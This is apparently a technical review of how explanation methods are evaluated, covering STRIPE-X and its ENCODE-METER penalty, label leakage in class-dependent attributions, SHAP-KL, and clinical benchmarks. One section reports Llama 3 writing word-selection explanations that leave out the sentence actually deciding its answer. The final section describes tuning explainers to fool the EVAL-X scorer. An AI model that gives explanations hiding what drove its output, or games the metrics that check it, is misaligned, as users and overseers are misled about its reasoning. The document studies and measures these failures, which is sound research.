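Puli and colleagues' STRIPE-X, short for "strongly information-penalized evaluator", subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a multiple of ENCODE-METER, their measure of how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the selected values. ENCODE-METER is zero for every explainer that does not encode, so the penalty lowers only the scores of encoding explainers. It is meant to push those scores below −H(y), the lowest EVAL-X score possible without encoding.

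### What ENCODE-METER measures

ENCODE-METER is an average of conditional mutual information:

φ(e) = E[ I(E_v ; y | x_v = u) ]

The average is over the explanations (v, u) that the explainer returns. Each term covers every input with the values u, including those for which the explainer chose a different mask, and measures how much learning whether the explainer chose v reduces the label's entropy on average.

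In the three-bit example, the marginal encoder shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. Suppose it returns "a = 1". Knowing whether the encoder chose a is the same as knowing c, which adds 0.102 nats of information about the label once a is known. By symmetry, the other three explanations give the same value, so the encoder's meter is 0.102 nats.

Puli and colleagues prove that the meter is zero exactly when an explainer does not encode. For given values u, the mutual information is an average of KL divergences between the label's distribution with and without knowledge of E_v. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when the label and E_v are independent given x_v = u. If the explainer does not encode, this independence holds for almost every explanation, so the average over explanations is zero. Conversely, if that average is zero, almost all of its non-negative terms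 must be zero, so the independence holds and the explainer does not encode.

The meter is related to the KL term in the EVAL-X shortfall but differs in size. The KL term covers only the inputs for which the explainer chose v, and equals 0.116 nats for the marginal encoder. The meter also covers inputs that have the same values but received another mask. The divergence for those inputs is 0.087 nats, and the meter is the average of the two, 0.102 nats. When an explainer rarely chooses v for inputs with the values u, the meter can be close to zero even though the choice reveals a lot about the label.

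### The penalized score

STRIPE-X subtracts the meter with a weight α:

STRIPE-X(e) = EVAL-X(e) − α × φ(e)

The marginal encoder has an EVAL-X score of −0.441. With the penalty, its score falls below that of the explainer that always shows a (−0.611) once α exceeds about 1.7, and below that of the one that always shows c (−0.693) once α exceeds about 2.5. The table gives the corresponding figures for other selectors, assuming that every probability is exact. Its last column uses α = 20, the value in all of Puli and colleagues' experiments.

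| Selector | Encodes? | EVAL-X | Meter | α needed to push the score below −0.693 | STRIPE-X at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | no | −0.325 | 0 | none is enough | −0.325 |
| always a | no | −0.611 | 0 | none is enough | −0.611 |
| always c | no | −0.693 | 0 | none is enough | −0.693 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 (marginal) | yes | −0.441 | 0.102 | 2.5 | −2.476 |
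| a and c if c = 1, b alone if c = 0 | yes | −0.383 | 0.051 | 6.1 | −1.401 |
| a if the label is probably 1, b if it is probably 0 | yes | −0.611 | 0.286 | 0.3 | −6.327 |
| c if the label is probably 1, nothing otherwise | yes | −0.693 | 0.368 | any above 0 | −8.054 |
| all three bits, but a alone for the input (1, 0, 1) | yes | −0.340 | 0.005 | 77 | −0.431 |

At α = 20, all the encoders except the last score far below the floor. The last one encodes on only one of the eight inputs and still scores above both constant explainers.

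Like EVAL-X, STRIPE-X is a weak detector for any non-negative α, because the penalty can only lower a score and only non-encoding explainers achieve the highest EVAL-X score. A large α matters only for strong detection.

### The theorem and the order of its quantifiers

Puli and colleagues state in their main theorem that, for any explainer e that encodes and any e′ that does not, there is a threshold α* such that e′ scores higher than e whenever α > α*. The theorem assumes that the label entropies H(y) and H(y | x) are finite.

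The proof compares both explainers with the floor. The meter of e′ is zero, so its STRIPE-X score equals its EVAL-X score, which is at least −H(y). The EVAL-X score of e is at most −H(y | x). The distance between these two bounds is the mutual information I(x; y), so a penalty larger than I(x; y) is certain to push e below the floor. This happens whenever

α > I(x; y) / φ(e).

In the three-bit example, I(x; y) is 0.368 nats, so the proof guarantees that any α above 3.6 is enough for the marginal encoder. The actual threshold is only 2.5 because the marginal encoder's EVAL-X score starts below the maximum.

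The threshold depends on φ(e), so the theorem provides a suitable α only for each encoder separately. But a user has to choose α before scoring an unknown explainer, and strong detection requires this one value to work for every pair. The theorem provides such a value only if the meters of all encoders stay above some positive number.

They do if there are finitely many possible inputs and each input always receives the same mask, because then there are only finitely many explainers. The three-bit example has eight inputs and eight masks, so there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, explainers. The smallest positive meter among them is 0.0046, for explainers like the one in the last row of the table. Those explainers also need the largest α, so STRIPE-X is a strong detector for this example with any α above about 77.

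With a continuous input, the meters can come arbitrarily close to zero, so no single α pushes every encoding explainer's score below the floor. Suppose the three-bit example also has a continuous noise measurement. An explainer could show c and the bit it points to for most inputs, but hide c whenever the noise is in a certain range. If it hides c for 10% of inputs, the meter is about 0.0006, and α must exceed roughly 590 to push the score below the floor. If it hides c for 1%, the required α is about 63,000. Reducing the share of encoded inputs tenfold raises the threshold about a hundredfold, because encoded explanations make up less of the average and each choice is also rarer among inputs with the same values.

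Raising α can also penalize a mostly good explainer too heavily. The explainer that hides c for 10% of inputs has an EVAL-X score of −0.337, close to the maximum of −0.325, and its explanations are complete for the other 90%. With α at 600, it scores below an explainer that always shows c and tells the user nothing about the label. Anyone choosing an explanation to use, rather than screening for codes, would want to see the EVAL-X score and the meter separately.

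### Estimating the meter with a second model

On real data, the probabilities in the meter have to come from trained models. Mutual information is symmetric, which gives a choice of what to predict. One can measure how much the selection changes the prediction of the label, or how much the label changes the prediction of the selection. Puli and colleagues use the latter form:

φ(e) = E[ KL( P(E_v | x_v, y) ‖ P(E_v | x_v) ) ]

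Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Train an EVAL-X network to predict the label from masked inputs.
2. Run the explainer on the training data, number the distinct masks it produces, and record which mask each input received.
3. Train a second network to predict that number from a masked input and an extra slot for the label. The slot contains the true label in one copy of each example and a null value in the other.
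4. For each test explanation, draw labels from the EVAL-X network. Compare the second network's probability that the explainer chose this mask when the slot contains the drawn label with its probability when the slot is null. The average KL divergence between the two is the estimate.

Step 3 hides features with a mask drawn at random from the explainer's masks, which may differ from the one the explainer chose for that input. The network therefore also receives the values of a for inputs where the explainer selected b. Without such cases, it could not learn how often the same values lead to a different selection.

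Step 1 draws whole masks from the same list of the explainer's masks and applies them to unrelated inputs. The original EVAL-X instead kept each feature by a coin flip. The explainer's masks are still independent of the label, so the network still can't learn a code. If the explainer selects few features, the network also trains on small selections, which coin flips rarely produce for large inputs. However, the evaluator needs a new EVAL-X network for each explainer.

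For the marginal encoder's explanation "a = 1", an ideal second network gives the following probabilities that the encoder chose to show a.

| Label slot | Probability that the encoder chose a | KL divergence from the null answer | Share of drawn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 0.500 | | |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.041 | 70% |
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.243 | 30% |

The weighted average is 0.102, the same as before. Using the true labels of the test inputs in step 4 would lower the estimate to 0.062, because the label is 1 for 90% of the inputs that received this explanation. A label drawn from EVAL-X is 1 with probability 70%, which is the rate among all inputs with a = 1.

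Training a new selection network for every explainer takes a lot of computation when there are many to compare, so Puli and colleagues also describe a version based on a generative model. This version draws a label from EVAL-X given the selected values, then uses the generative model to produce a complete input that fits both the values and the label. It runs the explainer on this new input and records whether the explainer chooses the same mask. Repeating this gives pairs of labels and selections, from which a standard estimator can compute their mutual information.

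For "a = 1" in the three-bit example, this means drawing a label, filling in plausible values of b and c, and checking whether the encoder shows a. The same generative model works for any number of explainers. But the evaluator must be able to run each explainer on new inputs, whereas the four-step procedure needs only a record of the explainer's selections. Realistic completions are also hard to generate for photographs or medical records, and an explainer may behave differently on unrealistic ones. All the published experiments use the four-step procedure.

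### Simulated data and composite photographs

Puli and colleagues first tested STRIPE-X on the two simulated datasets where EVAL-X had scored the marginal encoder above the constant explainer, which always shows *a*. They used decision trees at most five levels deep to predict the selections. On both datasets, STRIPE-X scored the position-based, prediction-based and marginal encoders below the floor of −0.69 and the constant explainer above it. REAL-X restricted to one feature also scored below the floor, as expected from its close match with the marginal encoder.

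The test on photographs used the same composites as the earlier ROAR and EVAL-X tests. In each composite, a color determines which of two animals supplies the label. Puli and colleagues used 8,000 composites for training, 2,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Both the EVAL-X model and the selection model were 34-layer residual networks. The selection model received the label as an extra image channel with the same value at every pixel.

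The first two score columns below are the published results, and the implied meter is their difference divided by 20. The next column gives the meter with perfect networks, assuming cats and dogs are equally common and always recognizable.

| Selector | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X at α = 20 | Implied meter | Meter with perfect networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the color and the animal that it points to (optimal) | no | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.002 | 0 |
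| always the lower animal (fixed) | no | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| only the animal that the color points to (marginal) | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 | 0.023 | 0.216 |
| the patch that best supports the prediction (prediction-based) | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 | 0.045 | depends on how ties are broken |
| the upper or lower color patch, depending on the label (position-based) | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 | 0.263 | 0.693 |

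STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explainers above all three encoders, which neither ROAR nor EVAL-X did. REAL-X, limited to one patch, also scored below the floor.

However, the result depends on α. The marginal encoder's EVAL-X score is 0.28 above the floor, and each unit of α lowers its STRIPE-X score by 0.023, so it drops below the floor only when α exceeds about 12. With α = 10 it would have scored −0.64, wrongly above the floor and close to the fixed explainer's score.

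A very large α causes the opposite mistake, making STRIPE-X report a code where none exists. The optimal explanation's meter should be exactly zero, because the displayed color determines the selection, but the networks estimated 0.002. This error lowers the explanation's score by only 0.04 nats at α = 20, but would push it below the floor at an α of about 175. The published scores are rounded to two decimals, so that threshold could be anywhere from about 140 to 240. Even 240 is well below the 590 needed to catch an explainer that hides a control-flow feature for 10% of inputs in the three-bit example.

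The encoders' measured meters were also far too low. With perfect networks, the marginal encoder would have a meter of 0.216 and would fall below the floor at an α of about 1.9 instead of 12. One possible reason is how the selection model was trained. If it makes little use of the label slot, its outputs with and without the label are nearly the same, and the estimate approaches zero whatever the explainer does. Puli and colleagues trained this model with strong weight decay, which discourages large weights, and stopped when its validation loss was lowest. Both steps limit false alarms for non-encoding explainers, but they may also hide weak codes.

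Puli and colleagues warn that a large α penalizes non-encoding explainers for errors in the meter, while a small α lets some encoders score well. They chose α = 20 because it separated the known encoders from the known non-encoders in all their experiments. A user could calibrate α for an unfamiliar dataset in the same way, by building a few encoders and constant explainers for it. But this would show only that α is large enough for codes as strong as the ones the user built.

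### Explanations written by Llama 3

The explainers in these tests were either built to encode or, in the case of REAL-X, trained under a tight size limit. Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a Meta language model not trained to score well on an explanation benchmark. Other researchers had used explanations from large language models to train smaller models. If such explanations encode, the smaller model may learn to ignore inputs that influenced the larger model but did not appear in its explanations.

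The test used 10,000 artificial film reviews. The first sentence of each review described the reviewer's day with one adjective and the film with another. A short second sentence either confirmed this description or told the reader to swap the two adjectives, so it is a control-flow input, like the bit c. Llama 3 had to state the sentiment about the film and select the words from the review that explained it.

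Llama 3's selections showed marginal encoding for more than 70% of the data. They contained only the adjective that applied to the film and left out the second sentence, which determined the choice. For example, when a review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 selected "hollow" if the second sentence confirmed the description and "resplendent" if that sentence reversed it.

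To estimate the scores, Puli and colleagues kept only the reviews that received one of the five most common selections. This left 8,136 reviews, of which they used 6,102 for training, 1,017 for validation and 1,017 for testing. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, both to predict the sentiment from the selected words and to predict the selection. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the meter was 0.114, so at α = 20 the STRIPE-X score was

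−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 = −2.78,

far below the floor of −0.69. This conclusion depends much less on α than the one for the photographs, since any value above about 1.7 would have put the score below the floor. The EVAL-X score alone would not have revealed the code, because it was above the floor.

In their abstract, Puli and colleagues describe this as encoding that occurred despite a prompt designed to prevent it. The prompt told Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at, and its worked examples explained how the second sentence determines the sentiment. But the prompt also asked for "as few words as possible". A model that prioritizes brevity will drop the control sentence, much as REAL-X drops a control-flow feature under a strict size limit. The experiment did not test whether the encoding would persist without the request for brevity. Puli and colleagues suggest that a search over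 prompts, or fine-tuning guided by STRIPE-X, might produce explanations that do not encode.

The paper also shows that encoding can arise when an explanation comes directly from a model's internal weights. Its example is a small attention model, which combines its inputs using weights that depend on those inputs. A control-flow input determines which of two other inputs the model attends to, and the model predicts the label as well as possible. If the explanation is the input with the highest attention weight, it reveals one of those two inputs but never the control-flow input, so it encodes even though no one trained a selector.

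### Rare and unique selections

Restricting the Llama 3 test to five selections left out 1,864 reviews, almost 19%. If an explainer encoded only through its less common selections, this version of the test would miss the encoding. Filtering reviews by their selections also changes which reviews P(y | x_v) averages over, which could in principle make an explainer appear to encode when it does not encode on the full data. This effect is unlikely to explain the Llama 3 result, because the explanations visibly omit the control sentences.

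The artificial reviews all had the same structure, so "the adjective for the film" was in a predictable position and the same few masks recurred. Reviews written by people differ in length and wording, so a list of selected word positions might occur only once in a dataset. A mask might also occur only once when an image explainer selects dozens of individual pixels. Both the photographs and the reviews therefore tested STRIPE-X under favorable conditions, with a handful of masks that each occurred many times.

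When almost every mask is unique, the selection model has no repeated examples from which to learn when the explainer chooses a given mask. More data would not fully solve the problem, because the value of the ideal meter also shrinks. For any given values, the information in E_v cannot exceed its entropy, which is very low because this indicator almost always equals 0.

An explainer can exploit this by varying parts of its mask that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose the three-bit example also contains three irrelevant measurements and three irrelevant coin flips, one for each measurement. The marginal encoder shows a or b as before, but now also shows each measurement whose coin lands heads. It never shows the coins. This gives sixteen masks instead of two, and among inputs that match the values shown under a given mask, the encoder chooses that mask for only one in sixteen.

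| Marginal encoder | EVAL-X | Meter | STRIPE-X at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| without irrelevant measurements | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.476 |
| with three measurements shown or hidden at random | −0.441 | 0.008 | −0.595 |

The padded encoder hides c as completely as before, but its STRIPE-X score is above both the floor and the −0.611 of an explainer that always shows a. These figures assume perfect probabilities, so better training of the two networks would not help. Each additional measurement roughly halves the meter reading again. Setting α = 20 does not catch the padded encoder, but the theorem still holds because, for each version of the encoder, some larger α would catch it.

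The KL term in the EVAL-X shortfall does not shrink in this way. It remains 0.116 nats for the padded encoder because it measures how much the label's distribution changes for the inputs that received a given mask, however few they are. The proof of strong detection would also work with this term as the penalty, since it too is zero exactly when an explainer does not encode. Estimating it requires a predictor, trained on the explainer's own selections, that can detect the code across many different masks. A network could do this, even for masks absent from its training data, if it used whether a or b is visible and ignored the irrelevant measurements.

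Coarser features are a simpler remedy for images. Jethani and colleagues' X-ray explainers selected blocks of neighboring pixels, which reduces the number of possible masks, although even 20 blocks allow more than a million masks. A code that uses single pixels, such as the one L2X learned for handwritten digits, is easier to detect with STRIPE-X because the code needs only about ten masks, and each one occurs in thousands of images.

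### Work since 2024

No independent replication or detailed criticism of STRIPE-X appears to have been published by December 2026. Researchers have continued to study the problems it addresses, but with other measures.

Ellinson and colleagues do not cite STRIPE-X in their 2026 paper on Hide&Seek, although the hidden switch features they study are a form of encoding. They measure how often an explainer marks the switch feature as important. They prove that joint training can favor an explainer that omits this feature at least as often as its most common range of values occurs. In their synthetic data that range occurs half the time, and INVASE omitted the switch feature at almost exactly that rate. The switch feature made up nearly all of the relevant features INVASE missed, since adding it back where it was missing raised the share found from 83–90% to at least 99.8% on all three datasets.

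This measure needs no second model and no choice of α, and it works for any number of masks. It would expose the padded encoder, because c never appears in that encoder's explanations. But unlike STRIPE-X, it requires researchers to know which feature is the switch, and they rarely can outside synthetic data.

Two of the three researchers behind STRIPE-X have since studied written explanations, which their definition of encoding did not cover. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) study whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to account for the model's output. One can test this for a selection of features by varying the features left out. A written explanation doesn't specify which features were left out, so their metric, SCSuff, measures sufficiency using alternative inputs that the language model itself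 generates to fit the explanation.

They prove that the same explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. In the film review example, the single word "hollow" would be an insufficient explanation if the alternative inputs included reviews in which the day was hollow and the film was splendid. The same word would look sufficient if the model generated only reviews in which "hollow" describes the film. EVAL-X and STRIPE-X also depend on the distribution of inputs, but they take it from a dataset, so it is the same for every explainer.

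Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations from language models were generally insufficient, and that sufficiency was only weakly correlated with a model's size or accuracy. SCSuff agreed with tests that altered the inputs, where such tests were possible. They could also use the model's internal activations to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest. But an insufficient explanation may simply omit information, so these results do not show how often the models encode.

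*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) has language models choose their three most important factors from a fixed list instead of using free text. The test then changes the input to measure each factor's effect on the model's output. To measure sufficiency, for example, it keeps one factor, removes the other information that can be changed, and records how often the output stays the same. The three factors the models cited were not reliably the three strongest. The test also checks whether any uncited factor has a stronger effect than a cited one. This check could reveal a hidden control-flow input without a model of how the explainer selects inputs.

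## Explainers that are given the label

The guarantees for EVAL-X and STRIPE-X assume that an explainer chooses features from the input alone. Many popular attribution methods also take the class to explain as an input. If the user enters the true label, it can influence which features appear in the explanation. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled* and prove that it can make an explanation score higher than the complete input.

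### Explaining one class at a time

A class-dependent method takes an input x and a class k, and returns feature scores e(x, k) that differ between at least two classes. SHAP divides the probability of class k among the features as Shapley values. LIME fits a linear model to that probability near the input. Grad-CAM, which works only on convolutional image networks, uses the gradient of the class's output with respect to an inner layer. *FastSHAP* (2021) describes an amortized version of SHAP. In one of its tests, methods that compute each explanation from scratch needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single forward pass.

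Keeping the highest-scoring features turns the scores into a selection. In the three-bit example, where the label usually copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, the Shapley values for the input (1, 0, 1) are as follows.

| Class explained | a | b | c | Two highest-scoring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | a and c |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | b and c |

The signs flip because the two probabilities add up to 1. A user who always asks about the label that occurred will therefore see a for some copies of this input and b for others, depending only on the label.

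### Scoring higher than the complete input

Suppose an explainer must show exactly two bits and knows the label. It shows c with the bit that c points to when that bit agrees with the label, and c with the other bit when it does not. In the first case, which covers 90% of inputs, an ideal EVAL-X gives the label a probability of 0.9. In the second case the informative bit is hidden, so EVAL-X answers 0.5. The average score is

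0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.095 − 0.069 = −0.164 nats,

well above the −0.325 of the complete input. The whole gain comes from the 10% of cases with a flipped label, where the complete input would have given the label a probability of only 0.1. Selecting the two highest Shapley values for the true label also scores −0.164, so an ordinary attribution method can leak this much without anyone having designed it to.

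The first of three lemmas by Jethani and colleagues states that, for some data, a class-dependent method can select a fixed share of the features that predicts the true label better on average than all of them. In their proof, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, x₂ is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. The explainer shows x₁ when x₁ favors the observed label and the uninformative x₂ otherwise. This raises the average log-likelihood from −0.650 with both features to −0.550.

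They also give a clinical example. A patient's discharge summary includes "pt denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission given the whole summary is 55%. Without the word "denies", the summary appears to report chest pain, and the chance of readmission looks like 80%. If the patient was readmitted, "denies" receives a low score because it counts against the observed label.

The second lemma rules this out for class-independent methods, which compute their scores from x alone. Their average log-likelihood under ideal probabilities never exceeds that of the complete input, the same limit that underlies the weak-detection theorem for EVAL-X. The limit applies only to the average, so a single input can score higher. When an explainer shows nothing, for example, a flipped label gets a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, but the total drop in log-likelihood on the other inputs is larger than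 this gain.

Together, the two lemmas imply that if an explanation scores higher than the complete input under the same EVAL-X network, either the explainer had access to the label or the network's probabilities are wrong.

A lower score does not rule out leakage. Suppose the explainer can show only one of the three bits. It shows a or b if either equals the label, preferring the one that c points to, and otherwise shows c. Its score of −0.373 is higher than −0.441, the best possible without the label, but lower than −0.325, so the check does not detect the leak.

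### Using the predicted class instead

One remedy is to explain the class that the model predicts. The prediction is a function of x, so the method becomes class-independent and the second lemma applies. However, the third lemma of Jethani and colleagues shows that, for some inputs, the selected features can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

The proof uses two binary features and three classes. Class 1 is always the prediction, with no ties, because the other two classes share the remaining probability. The explainer shows x₁ if x₁ = 1 and x₂ otherwise.

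| x₁, x₂ | Share of inputs | Probability of class 1 given both | Feature shown | Probability of class 1 given that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0.5 | x₁ | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 40% | 1 | x₁ | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0.5 | x₂ | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 10% | 0.5 | x₂ | 0.9 |

The prediction looks too certain for half of the inputs. Taken literally, the lemma is a weak argument against class-dependent methods in particular, because an explainer that always shows x₁ also turns 0.5 into 0.75 for the input (1, 1). But the errors of that constant explainer cancel out, so the average probability of class 1 is 0.70 both with x₁ alone and with both features. The explainer in the table raises the average to 0.74, because choosing features that favor the prediction creates a bias in one direction.

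Common evaluation criteria can reward this bias. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares criteria that track only the model's score for the predicted class. One of them, sufficiency, is the class's probability given the full input minus its probability given only the selected features, and lower values are better. If the model predicts ideally from partial inputs, then for the input (0, 0), showing both features gives 0, while showing only x₂ gives 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the misleading explanation gets the better result.

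### The inclusion curve

The lemmas concern selections, but most attribution methods return a score for every feature and leave open how many to keep. Jethani and colleagues therefore score many sizes at once. They keep the top n% of features for each test input, measure the log-likelihood of the true labels with an EVAL-X network, and plot the result as n rises from 0 to 100. The area under this inclusion curve, or iAUC, is

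iAUC = E[ log q(y | m(x, topₙ(e))) ]

where topₙ(e) is the mask that keeps the top n%, and the average runs over the test data and over all values of n. In practice they measure 13 points on the curve and join them with straight lines. Higher values are better.

Among methods without access to the true label, the one with the highest iAUC minimizes the average KL divergence of the label distribution given the top features from the distribution given the full input. This result motivates the definition of a distribution-aware method as a class-independent method that scores features by how much the whole label distribution changes when the input is altered, and ranks explanations higher when they change it less. REAL-X is distribution-aware because it trains its selector to keep the KL divergence small.

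A high iAUC does not guarantee the best selection at every size. Jethani and colleagues give an example with three features. The first two predict the label perfectly together but poorly alone, while the third is nearly perfect alone. The third is therefore the best single feature, and the first two are the best pair. A ranking that puts the third feature first must also include it in the top two, so no ranking gives the best selection at both sizes.

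### SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL

Optimizing iAUC directly is difficult because selecting the top features has no useful gradient. Jethani and colleagues instead built two simpler distribution-aware methods from Shapley values. Where SHAP values a subset of features by the probability it gives to one class, SHAP-KL uses

v(s) = −KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_s) )

so a subset is worth more the closer it brings the label distribution to the one given the full input. SHAP-KL estimates the resulting Shapley values separately for each input, whereas FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output them in one pass. On 2,500 retinal images, the explanations took about half a minute with FastSHAP-KL and 106 hours with SHAP-KL, although FastSHAP-KL first needed 49 hours of training.

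For the three-bit input (1, 0, 1), SHAP-KL assigns 0.339 to a, −0.184 to b and 0.213 to c, whichever label occurred. These values add up to 0.368, the divergence between the label's distribution given the input and its distribution given no features. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) proves that attributions of this kind always add up to that divergence.

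The next table gives ideal EVAL-X scores for the top features. SHAP-S is SHAP with an EVAL-X network in place of the original model. The iAUC column averages the scores across the three sizes.

| Method | One bit | Two bits | Three bits | iAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S for the true label | −0.373 | −0.164 | −0.325 | −0.288 |
| SHAP-S for the predicted label | −0.441 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.364 |
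| SHAP-KL | −0.441 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.364 |

SHAP-KL reaches the highest iAUC possible without the label. But its top feature is always the bit that c points to, so keeping only that feature gives the marginal encoder, which omits c from the explanation. A distribution-aware method, which avoids label leakage, can therefore still encode.

SHAP-KL also loses some detail, since the value of 0.339 for a does not show whether a supports a label of 1 or 0. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, similarly object that reducing a distribution to one number hides which part of it a feature affects. Some such loss is unavoidable. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove that any method satisfying the standard Shapley axioms for several outputs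 must explain each output separately. SHAP-KL produces a single list by merging the outputs first, so its attributions add up to a divergence and not to the probability of any class.

### Ten methods on clinical data

Jethani and colleagues compared three distribution-aware and seven class-dependent methods on three tasks:

- detecting right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, in 2,163 test ECGs;
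- grading diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale in 2,500 test photographs of the retina;
- predicting readmission within 30 days from 584 test discharge summaries.

Jethani and colleagues first gave the class-dependent methods the true label. On all three datasets, many of these methods scored higher with a subset of the features than the complete input did. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly scored lower than the complete input, but FastSHAP-KL scored slightly higher on the retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on the discharge notes. Neither method can leak the label, so these higher scores must come from errors in the EVAL-X network. Puli and colleagues later cited the retinal result as an example of such errors. The class-dependent methods exceeded the complete input's score by more, which Jethani and colleagues attribute mainly to leakage. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that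 the network's errors are about as large on one method's selections as on another's.

They then repeated the comparison with the predicted class, which removes the leak. The table gives the iAUC of each method.

| Method | Type | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| SHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
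| FastSHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| Grad-CAM | class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| FastSHAP | class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-S | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Integrated Gradients | class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
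| SmoothGrad | class-dependent | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

The distribution-aware methods did better on average for the ECGs (−0.072 against −0.100) and the retinal images (−1.625 against −1.688), but slightly worse for the discharge notes (−0.626 against −0.623). Results varied a lot around these averages. REAL-X had the best result on the ECGs, though Grad-CAM's was within the margin of error, and the second-worst on the retinal images. On the discharge notes it failed to train at any of five settings.

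Comparing SHAP-KL with SHAP-S, and FastSHAP-KL with FastSHAP, is more informative because each pair differs mainly in whether it explains one class or the whole distribution. The version that explains the whole distribution did better in both comparisons on the ECGs and the retinal images. It did worse in both on the notes, by 0.004 and 0.007, which is close to the margin of error. SHAP-KL also did better than SHAP-S on the CIFAR-10 photographs (−1.008 against −1.461). The theory does not require explaining the whole distribution to do better every time, because it concerns the method with the highest possible iAUC, and none of these methods optimizes iAUC directly.

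Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods without reservation only when the alternative would use the true label. For predicted labels, they advise plotting each candidate method's inclusion curve to check how much of the model's performance the method's top features retain.

### When one class is the right question

Class-dependent methods remain useful when the same class is of interest for every input. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules inhibit the growth of a bacterium. A chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule raise the predicted probability of inhibition, and an explanation of the whole distribution would mix these with the parts that lower it. Because the class is fixed in advance, the explanation depends only on the input and cannot leak the label on average. But iAUC is a poor measure of class-specific explanations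 because it rewards predicting whichever label occurred, and how best to evaluate them remains an open question.

In other settings, a user who sees the explanation for only one class may miss the evidence for the others. The five-level retinal task would require five explanations per image, and Jethani and colleagues doubt that users can realistically combine that many.

### Extending the definition of encoding

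As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extension of Puli and colleagues' definition to explainers that see the label. Ellinson and colleagues prove their 2026 results on leakage for selectors that see only x. The closest candidate is an older result by Oosterhuis and colleagues, who prove that a selection adds no information about the label exactly when its probability, given the selected values, does not depend on the label. They too define the selector as a function of x, but their proof, a short application of Bayes' rule, would also hold for a selector that sees the label.

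Under this condition, the two-bit explainer that scores −0.164 counts as encoding. Among all inputs with a = 1 and c = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9, but when the explainer shows those two bits, the label is always 1. The example also shows that EVAL-X no longer achieves even weak detection once explainers can see the label, because an encoding explainer scores higher than every non-encoding one.

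But the condition does not catch every leak. Suppose that two features (f, g) take the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The label is always 1 for (1, 0), always 0 for (0, 1), and a coin flip for (1, 1). Given only f = 1, the label is 1 with probability 90%, and given only g = 1, it is 0 with probability 90%. An explainer shows both features for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For (1, 1), it shows only one feature, which nine times in ten is the one that favors the true label.

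When this explainer shows f alone, the label is 1 in 90% of cases, the same rate as for f = 1 in general. The selection therefore gives no information about the label beyond the displayed value, so the explainer passes the test and its ENCODE-METER is zero. Yet it scores higher than the complete input under an ideal EVAL-X (−0.036 against −0.077), because it makes a coin flip look predictable. The stricter rule of Oosterhuis and colleagues, under which the probability of a selection may depend only on the selected values, would reject this explainer because its choice depends on both the label and the hidden feature.

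## Gaming the evaluator and errors in its estimates

The theorems about EVAL-X and STRIPE-X assume exact label probabilities. Real evaluators estimate these probabilities with a trained network, which makes mistakes, and anyone who knows how the network is trained can tune an explainer to it. Hsia and colleagues did this with film reviews and concluded that EVAL-X's scores cannot serve as a benchmark.

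### Choosing words that favor the predicted label

Hsia and colleagues tested two schemes for choosing words. Both start from the label that a classifier predicts for the whole review. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, labels 92.5% of the test reviews correctly.

The word-ratio scheme needs only the training data. For every word and label, it divides the word's frequency in reviews with that label by its frequency in the other reviews. The explanation consists of the words in the review with the highest ratios for the predicted label.

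The evaluator-copy scheme picks words for which EVAL-X outputs the predicted label. With access to EVAL-X's weights, one such word is enough to make EVAL-X's accuracy equal the classifier's. Hsia and colleagues also tried the scheme without the weights. They trained four copies of EVAL-X on the same data with different random seeds and combined the copies' choices by majority vote.

| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy, word-ratio scheme | EVAL-X accuracy, evaluator-copy scheme |
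|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 77.6% | not reported |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 20 | 89.4% | not reported |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 70 | not reported | 87.5% |
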